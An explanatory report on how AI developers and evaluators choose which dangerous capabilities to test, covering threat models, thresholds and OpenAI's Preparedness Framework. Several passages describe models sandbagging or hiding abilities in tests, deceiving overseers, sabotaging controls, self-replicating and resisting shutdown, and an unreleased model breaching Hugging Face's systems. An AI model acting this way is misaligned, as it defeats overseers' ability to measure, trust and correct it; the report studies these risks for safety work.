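# How AI safety teams choose which emerging capabilities to monitor

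## Why safety teams must choose what to watch

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as giving someone real help in making a biological weapon. Government institutes and independent evaluators run their own tests. None of these teams can test for everything, so each examines a few abilities closely, checks some others occasionally and doesn't test the rest.

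A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to or tested for it. The designers of a pocket calculator chose each of its few capabilities. General-purpose AI models, which write software, answer questions about law or chemistry and operate computers, acquire theirs through training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, developers feed a network very large amounts of data, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal connections when it makes mistakes. Developers choose the data and the exercises but not the individual skills that result, and new skills "sometimes emerge unpredictably".

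The same model performs differently depending on the prompt, whether it has a web browser and how much computing time it gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who can only put questions to a model cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, so their results depend on the techniques they use. Test results also go out of date. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's guide to practice among large developers, warns that users keep finding better techniques after a release, so a model may be able to do things months later that it could not do at launch.

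Some abilities appear as by-products of training for something else, though it can be hard to tell when this has happened. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes those skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and states that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The blogger beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that explicit reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, contributed more than scale or a research breakthrough. The disagreement matters because a safety team can identify directly trained skills from the training plan, but if hacking ability results from better programming, the team has to work out what else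 a better programmer could do.

### One capability, from first notice to retest

Anthropic's work on biological weapons shows how a general worry becomes a regular test, and which resources run short in the process. Anthropic (2026) published the details in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a long technical document in which a developer describes a new model and its test results.

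Someone first has to notice that models might help with a dangerous task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically pick broad areas of risk and then ask specialists how an attack might unfold, drawing on past cases and estimates of what models will soon be able to do. These conversations produce a threat model, which describes in detail how a capability could lead to a particular harm and who would cause it. Anthropic has two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who make and use a known weapon. The other concerns expert-backed teams that make a new weapon, which could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic mainly studies whether models can help with long, many-step projects, rather than whether they can answer single questions. Few people can advise on these threats,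 and Anthropic relied on two experts for the chemical ones.

Next the team designs a capability evaluation, a test of how well a model can do a given task. Evaluations vary widely in the time and resources they need. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparing a new model with older ones on automated question sets takes days, and that testing whether the model removes a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The Forum calls simulating a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it, "extremely resource intensive" and says it may not be feasible for every model.

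One of Anthropic's trials shows how much time a single test can take. The company asked doctoral-level biologists without weapons experience to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six worked with the internet alone, ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve with Mythos Preview. Each had 16 hours, which the two model-assisted groups could spread over three days. If all 28 used their full allowance, the writing alone took almost 450 hours. The results then had to be graded on a 96-point scheme, which included 18 errors serious enough to make the whole procedure fail. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, against 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have counted an average below 1.8 as notable.

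A poor test result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. Anthropic used a version of its model without the usual safeguards, gave it search and research tools, and rewrote prompts after failures. For automated tests, it reported the best score from several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. The human trials took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on the automated tests to argue that the final model was comparable.

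Computing power is another limit. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, examines a task in designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure a model's work. The reviewers price the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspect a larger allowance would have raised the model's score.

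Outside evaluators have even less time. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, but they can use their existing tools to find obvious problems. Giving them longer takes up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

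Safety teams must also decide which results would lead them to act. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to grade the model's help from 0 to 4. A median of 2, meaning help that saves an expert meaningful time, would suggest the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. The threshold for new weapons required a 4 from at least a third of the experts. The median was 2, two biology experts gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic applied its safeguards for known weapons and judged that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons. It conceded that, on a very literal reading of its policy, many models already give expert teams "significant help". Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

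*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a deeper criticism of such lines, which is that they use capability as a stand-in for risk without an estimate of how likely the harm is. American aviation regulators ask that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, but a score of 2 out of 4 is not based on any comparable figure.

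The work begins again with each new model, often with new tests because the old ones become too easy. Anthropic dropped several biology evaluations because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of the scale. The UK's AI Security Institute has likewise had to build harder cyber tests since 2023, moving from chat questions to simulated attacks with many steps. In June 2026 Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Mythos 5, below the threshold for new biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The accompanying system card ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by thezvi, who had recently worked through very similar documents for three other models. Leaders who must act on such findings have the same documents to read.

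### The stages of triage

No team has the resources to work through that whole chain for every ability it might worry about. Teams therefore make most of their choices earlier, through a kind of triage that takes less work.

Choosing what to watch begins with horizon scanning, a broad, organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Ziosi and colleagues describe several methods that AI developers could borrow from older industries, including brainstorming around "what if" questions and working backwards from a harm to its possible causes. Teams can also consult public catalogues of AI risks and databases of past incidents. However, a catalogue can give a false sense of completeness, and incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they overrepresent incidents that drew publicity.

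Safety teams filter out capabilities that do not warrant more work. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of basic computer use, which is commercially valuable but may need no extra safety testing if it adds little to what an attacker could already do. Developers also filter models. They usually skip the full assessment for a model that scores well below the leading ones on general tests, unless it has a specialised strength, as a model trained mainly on biological sequences would.

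Teams rank the remaining candidates to decide which ones get their limited hours. OpenAI, for instance, has published five criteria for this step. Capabilities near the top become tracked capabilities, which a team tests regularly against a threshold. Others that seem worth studying but do not yet have a threshold go on a watch list, which OpenAI calls Research Categories.

The team then tests regularly, and between full tests it can watch for indicators, which are easier to check. An indicator is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that suggests a feared development is more likely. An unusual jump in a model's score on a general science test during training might be one. Some developers also set an alert threshold below the capability threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold may cross the capability threshold before the next full test. Google DeepMind has tied its alert thresholds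 to its retesting schedule.

The last step is escalation, which means getting a finding to somebody who can act on it. Many developers separate the people who run the tests from those who decide on a release. The Frontier Model Forum favours this separation because it shields testers from project pressure, and the Forum wants the decision-makers to have the authority to stop a release or a training run. But the separation also adds a handover, where a warning can stall.

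### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to flag a danger that was real. Misses come in three kinds, and each calls for a different remedy.

An ability goes unmeasured when the scan misses it, or when the team filters it out or ranks it too low to test. Testing the capabilities already on the list more carefully does not fix this. An underestimate occurs when a team measures an ability but puts its level too low, or expects slower progress than follows. Late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. This problem may be growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. A warning goes unheeded when somebody sees the danger but nobody with the power to act does so in time, and better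 science will not fix that.

A false alarm flags a danger that was not real. Rules that reduce misses by flagging more abilities tend to produce more false alarms, which can far outnumber the real dangers. Suppose a team has 200 candidate abilities, four of them dangerous. A quick screen that catches nine in ten of the dangerous abilities and wrongly flags one in ten of the harmless ones would flag three or four real dangers and about twenty false alarms. A stricter screen would spare the team from investigating many of those false alarms, but would be more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

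The Frontier Model Forum leans towards flagging too much because it considers missing a harmful capability worse than running an extra round of tests. That seems right when a false alarm leads only to more testing, but sometimes it also deprives users of a useful product. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. thezvi found the range of biology questions that sent users to an older model "sometimes comically" broad.

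Each capability a team adds to its list leaves less expert time for testing the others. A team with 900 hours of expert time before a release could run two trials the size of Anthropic's virus study. If it split those hours across ten capabilities, each would get 90 hours, enough for five participants at 16 hours each. With five people split between two groups, only an enormous difference would stand out from chance, so a reassuring result would mean very little. Test designers also have to choose between breadth and depth within a single capability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) contrasts large sets of tasks with one or a few tasks that researchers can inspect closely.

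### What published frameworks have in common

Many developers have made their choices public in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve, as they stood in December 2025; METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It identifies a common core of biological weapons assistance, cyberattacks and automated AI research, the last because AI that speeds up its own development could set off a feedback loop. Sorting METR's summary by harm gives this picture:

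| Harm | Frameworks that name it |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Cyberattacks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere (as malware), G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Automated AI research | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Misalignment, loss of control or self-replication | Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, xAI |
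| Persuasion or manipulation | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |

Only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, so a company can name a harm without tracking it. The lists also change. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version in METR's comparison.

The overlap at the top of the table is some evidence that these dangers deserve attention, but weak evidence that the list is complete. Sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks at a single summit in Seoul in May 2024, and those that published later could read the earlier ones. Ziosi and colleagues add that many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to the tools, access and settings involved in its use.

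## OpenAI's five tests for a tracked capability

The most explicit published rule for choosing which capabilities to track is in section 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is the second version of the company's frontier safety framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that passes five tests:

1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability, as supplied by advanced AI, to severe harm.
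2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm.
4. Net new: without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those people. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of what to compare against.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

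OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost $5 billion would fall far short of that threshold, and OpenAI would deal with it through its other safety policies.

The result of the net-new test depends heavily on the comparison date. Suppose a novice completes a laboratory procedure in 10 of 100 attempts with the tools of 2021, and each of four successive models adds five successes. Each model seems only slightly better than the last, but the fourth triples the novice's 2021 success rate. A fixed date stops a developer from counting its own earlier models as part of the baseline. For AI self-improvement, however, OpenAI uses its researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi argues that a 2021 baseline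 would have put models very close to the first threshold already.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Fortune (2025) reported that this could apply even to a model at the highest risk level. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than the rival's.

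OpenAI tracks a capability only if it passes all five tests. If assessors recognised each property of a real danger nine times in ten, and their errors were independent, they would recognise all five only 59% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher because the plausibility and severity tests overlap in requiring a believable route to severe harm. Neither test covers how likely that route is, which is the weakness Ziosi and colleagues see in capability thresholds generally.

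OpenAI credits Meta's safety framework with informing its criteria, and thezvi had attacked Meta for proposing one of them, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But thezvi concedes that it makes sense to leave out harms that people can deal with after they start.

### Who applies the tests

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, approves the threat models for tracked capabilities and recommends changes to the framework. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year.

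The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can make decisions without it. thezvi writes that "It's Sam Altman's call", referring to OpenAI's chief executive, and would rather give separate vetoes to the testing team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Four vetoes would make warnings harder to ignore, but would also let any one of the four block a release over a false alarm. The board's power to reverse a decision is a weaker protection because directors must first learn of a problem and then choose to intervene.

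According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which does the testing, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

OpenAI describes its selection process as a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and the US government. The framework doesn't record how each candidate capability did on each test. It briefly explains the status changes made in 2025, and outsiders have to infer from those explanations how OpenAI applied the tests.

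### What each status requires

OpenAI has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). For each one, the company maintains a threat model and two capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping novices make a known biological weapon. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

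Before it releases a new frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests in all three areas. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. After reviewing the results, the advisory group can conclude that the model has reached the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

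Even a tracked capability may not get thorough tests of its own. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses their results as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category, reasoning that biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two examples of tracking in practice. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High threshold for biology. In August 2026, it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

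OpenAI promises much less for its five Research Categories. It says it will develop threat models for them, work on ways to measure them and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The advisory group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. OpenAI sets no deadlines for this work and defines no High or Critical thresholds for these categories, but it lists a possible response for each.

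| Research Category | What the model could do | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious attack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked area, require a report on safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way to bring out its real ability, or assume a cautious upper limit |
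| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Convert this to a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | If the model is High or Critical in a tracked area, require safeguards that hold up anyway |
| Nuclear and radiological | Substantially help someone create a nuclear or radiological threat | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

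Some of these responses could delay a release, so the status has consequences. But for long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, the response applies only if the model is already dangerous in one of the three tracked areas. thezvi objects particularly to the planned response to undermining safeguards, and would not consider releasing a highly capable model that was actively working against its controls, however robust the remaining controls seemed.

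ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gives the new version a more mixed review. The blog finds it clearer than its predecessor and welcomes its attention to misalignment during internal use, meaning the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions before anyone outside has access to it. It also calls the framework "underspecified", because OpenAI doesn't state how confident it must be that safeguards work.

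### Splitting model autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It also split model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and kept only the first of these as a tracked category.

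The old category was broad. A model would have reached the category's highest level if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction, escape despite OpenAI's existing security, or conduct AI research with no human help. OpenAI had grouped related risks partly for efficiency and to keep the list short. Separating them made sense because a test of research skill reveals little about whether a model could rent servers and keep itself running on them. It is harder to explain why the parts received different statuses.

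OpenAI's causal pathway for self-improvement, which the plausibility test requires, starts with AI that greatly accelerates AI research. New capabilities and dangers could then appear faster than people could identify and control them. The capability is fairly measurable because OpenAI can compare its researchers' output with their output in 2024. The risk is net new because no tool available in 2021 could automate AI research, and OpenAI calls it "potentially irremediable" because people might lose control of the systems involved. The case for severity is the weakest because OpenAI refers to "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences" without describing a specific chain of events that ends in thousands of deaths.

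Autonomous replication meets the severity test more clearly, since OpenAI's definition of the category includes causing severe harm. It also seems net new. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades, but they can't earn money to pay for their own servers or devise new ways to resist shutdown. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that controlling a model that had replicated and survived "would be very difficult", which suggests that people might not be able to undo the harm.

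The remaining tests are plausibility and measurability. OpenAI said it gave replication and long-range autonomy the lower status because their threat models were not yet mature enough. thezvi disagrees and points to RepliBench, a replication benchmark released that same week, whose results suggested that models were already close to being able to replicate. This answers part of the measurability objection. A benchmark can show whether a model could copy itself to a new server, but OpenAI asks for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a model that can copy itself might do little harm afterward.

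OpenAI seems to have applied its tests unevenly. Self-improvement passed even though its final harm is hard to specify, while replication failed because its threat model needed more work. OpenAI could reasonably defend the difference. Faster AI research could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, and OpenAI is unusually well placed to measure it because the work that might speed up is done by its own staff. But the five tests alone would not have produced that judgement about priorities.

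OpenAI treats long-range autonomy mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, a model with strong hacking skills is more worrying if it can pursue an attack for days without supervision. OpenAI proposes tightening the requirements for the tracked capabilities that autonomy amplifies, which is a reasonable way for a safety team to handle this kind of ability.

Under the 2023 rules, the ability to survive and replicate was enough to put a model at the Critical level, and OpenAI could not continue developing such a model until it reduced the risk. Under the 2025 rules, the listed response to replication is to start tracking it. OpenAI would then still have to write thresholds and choose safeguards, when it might already have a model with the ability.

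### Moving nuclear and radiological risk

Nuclear weapons easily pass two of the five tests. A nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more than thousands of people, and nobody could reverse it. It is less clear that they pass the net-new test, because states have built nuclear weapons without AI since the 1940s. To pass, the danger would have to come from a group that could not build one without AI, or from a state that could build one much faster with it.

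Plausibility is also uncertain. OpenAI says a working nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of expertise. A model might supply some of the expertise, but not the fissile material. For biological weapons, the physical materials are much easier to get, and missing knowledge is a larger part of what stops an attacker.

The clearest failure is on the measurability test. Much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is classified, and OpenAI concludes that outsiders "cannot" fully study the problem. An evaluator without a security clearance could ask a model for help with a weapon design, but could not reliably tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake.

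OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about nuclear weapons and tests whether they do. Those tests measure how often a model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals.

thezvi opposes most of the other demotions but accepts this one as sensible prioritisation, because biological weapons are by far the largest of the four weapons risks. The physical barriers make that a good argument. Secrecy is a weaker reason for a lower status, because it only means that OpenAI is the wrong organisation to run the test. People with security clearances could run it instead, and OpenAI says it will work with US national security officials on how to assess the risk. thezvi was surprised that the company and the government had not already solved this problem.

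### When nobody has built a test

Requiring a test for each tracked capability prevents empty commitments. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold will never trigger any safeguards, so a company can announce it without committing to anything. The requirement also lets experts spend their time on work that can produce an answer. A shorter list makes it easier to shift effort towards safeguards, which Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave as an aim of the 2025 changes in Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

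Measurability depends on the testers as well as on the danger. A capability can count as unmeasurable because it is hard to test in principle, because the relevant knowledge is secret, or because nobody has paid for the work. OpenAI decides how much to spend on new evaluations, so it partly controls which capabilities can count as measurable. This can cause problems even if everyone acts in good faith, because a busy team will tend to improve the tests that the next release requires, and a capability without a test can easily remain without one.

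OpenAI does not track sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, even though it could make all three tracked capabilities look weaker than they are. The company plans to respond to sandbagging by cautiously estimating the model's real ability, but this would help only if testers suspected that the model was sandbagging. thezvi thinks testers should always assume that it might be.

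Requiring clear measurements can also delay a warning. Under one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement is Critical when a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. thezvi calculates that at least three generations would go by before OpenAI could confirm this. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The earlier indicator would give more time to respond, but people could argue for months about whether a model qualified.

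thezvi's proposed remedy is to define High and Critical thresholds for the Research Categories anyway and let experts judge whether a model meets them. If the experts suspected that it did, OpenAI would treat it as if it had. An obvious reply is that rules based on suspicion would produce many false alarms and could hold up useful models for weak reasons. But OpenAI already relies on judgement in its tracked areas. Its advisory group considers all the available evidence as well as the test scores, and in August 2026 the company tightened its security because it could not rule out a Critical capability. It could do the same for replication if it had written down what a Critical level of replication would be.

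Thresholds only cover dangers that someone has already identified. OpenAI's 2023 framework described its categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a separate programme to look for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has no such programme, though OpenAI still promises to update its categories when it learns significant new information and still consults outside experts. thezvi objects that this means revising the list after a danger becomes known, whereas the earlier programme made someone responsible for looking for unknown dangers.

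OpenAI's main answer to these problems is its Research Categories. They cover capabilities that lack a good test or a mature threat model, so that OpenAI can develop what is missing and then track them. The promise is reasonable, and we can judge it by whether any capability has become tracked this way.

By early December 2026, the categories were almost 20 months old, and OpenAI had not announced a promotion in its main statements about the framework, though it could have recorded one in a model's system card. When the company described the framework's purpose in August 2026, it named the same tracked areas as in April 2025.

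The closest any Research Category has come to becoming a Tracked Category was through new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit those requirements. It sets out risk tiers for loss of control, a danger that overlaps with several Research Categories. It also sets tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a group, which OpenAI had split between its Tracked and Research Categories. The framework does not make any Research Category a Tracked Category, but it suggests that outside rules can bring a capability back into a company's formal assessments before the company's own criteria do.

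OpenAI has also changed its practice without changing a category's status. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring of the company's more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools. Among other things, the monitors look for attempts to defeat safeguards, which is the subject of one of the Research Categories. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. OpenAI was evidently willing to devote substantial computing power to a danger it had not formally promoted to tracked status.

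### Which version is in force

The April 2025 version remains in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework with help from outside organisations, but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite had already begun and that most of the document dated from 2023. However, OpenAI introduced the five tests and the Research Categories in 2025.

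The revision is later than OpenAI expected. In the 2025 version, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It was still using the 2025 definition on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Four weeks later, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for the evidence developers should provide before continuing to train advanced models. OpenAI had published no replacement for the five tests by early December.

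## Persuasion: one capability, different verdicts

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion, the only one of its four original tracked categories that it has removed altogether. In May, Anthropic left persuasion out of its own commitments because it did not think the capability was well enough understood. In September, Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a risk in a second framework without restoring persuasion to the first. The three companies had broadly similar models and could read the same research, so the differences mostly come from how each one decides which capabilities to track.

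### What each developer decided

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated models' persuasive ability by comparing them with people. Strongly persuasive material, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes people a lot of effort, and OpenAI worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost none. A model at the Medium level was about as persuasive as a typical op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", which seems to mean someone who can shift a nation's opinion. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI would not release a model that remained above Medium after safeguards.

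OpenAI explained the removal in a single paragraph of the 2025 version. It wrote that many of the challenges of persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It did not say which of its five tests persuasion had failed, though the wording suggests it was severity. OpenAI said in the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would rely instead on its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also supports industry and state efforts to label where online content comes from.

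OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category either, which implies a stronger judgement than that it can't be measured yet. The old persuasion category had also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Social engineering is now part of the Research Category for long-range autonomy, and deception is part of the one for undermining safeguards. The framework does not cover mass influence on public opinion.

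In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version that took effect that May and has since been replaced, Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models. It said it was consulting experts, but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Anthropic linked to its own research on measuring persuasiveness, so it had some way to test for the capability.

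It is less clear why Anthropic left persuasion off its watch list, since a serious risk without a clear threshold would seem to belong there. The list's only entry was cyber operations. Anthropic said it set its priorities using commissioned reports, outside experts, forecasters and conversations with other companies, but it did not publish the comparison that led it to list cyber operations and mention persuasion only in a footnote.

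Google DeepMind announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025 in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The threshold covers a model that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. Flynn, King and Dragan said it built on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026) still labels the threshold exploratory. When Google added lower warning levels to the framework in April 2026, it did not create one for manipulation.

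Google also had to decide how strongly to protect a manipulative model from theft. It recommended against security measures that would substantially slow innovation, because the harm would develop at a "lower velocity" and society could defend itself. Both companies believe society can do much to resist AI persuasion. OpenAI therefore removed the capability from its list, while Google kept it and recommended lighter security.

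The companies were also judging somewhat different things. Google DeepMind's researchers separate manipulation from rational persuasion (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses their reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the evidence. OpenAI's old category covered both. A chatbot that changed millions of minds with accurate statistics would have scored highly on OpenAI's scale but would not be manipulative under Google DeepMind's definition.

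### Objections to the removal

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions from outside the company. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated media, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion might be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to it.

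Former staff did not lead this criticism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Goldman and Kahn quote, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but he was objecting that OpenAI no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular purpose. Overall, he was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework.

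A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, defended OpenAI. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He said the risk is difficult to test before release and less clearly defined than the risk that a model will help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

Radsch's objection is the hardest of these for OpenAI to answer with the evidence it gave. Judging that persuasion is not severe enough requires some account of who is being persuaded, and a framework that counts only total deaths and dollars can miss serious harm to a small group. Still, OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold and assigned lesser harms to other teams. Whether that is adequate depends on those teams' work, which outsiders can only partly see.

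### The European Union's list

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides another way for a capability to get onto a company's list. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
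- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for risks beyond these four. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers compile a list by considering broad types of harm, including those to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. For each risk, developers write scenarios of how it might unfold. They then gather outside information, test the model, estimate the risk, monitor the model after release and decide whether the risk is acceptable, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out.

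The code's treatment of manipulation changed while experts were drafting it. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy with the latest draft because it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final version requires every developer that follows this part of the code to assess manipulation.

This largely explains why OpenAI listed manipulation in 2026, since its Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks as the code. The entry on manipulation suggests that the company had not changed its mind. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for the other three risks but defines none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. It estimates the probability and severity of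 the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the code, a developer has to estimate when its models will pass the next tier of each risk for which it has set tiers. OpenAI has published no manipulation tier on which to base such an estimate.

OpenAI's legal framework also has a much lower bar for harm than its Preparedness Framework. The legal framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But both thresholds apply to a single incident, and an influence campaign that works through millions of conversations over a year may never produce one.

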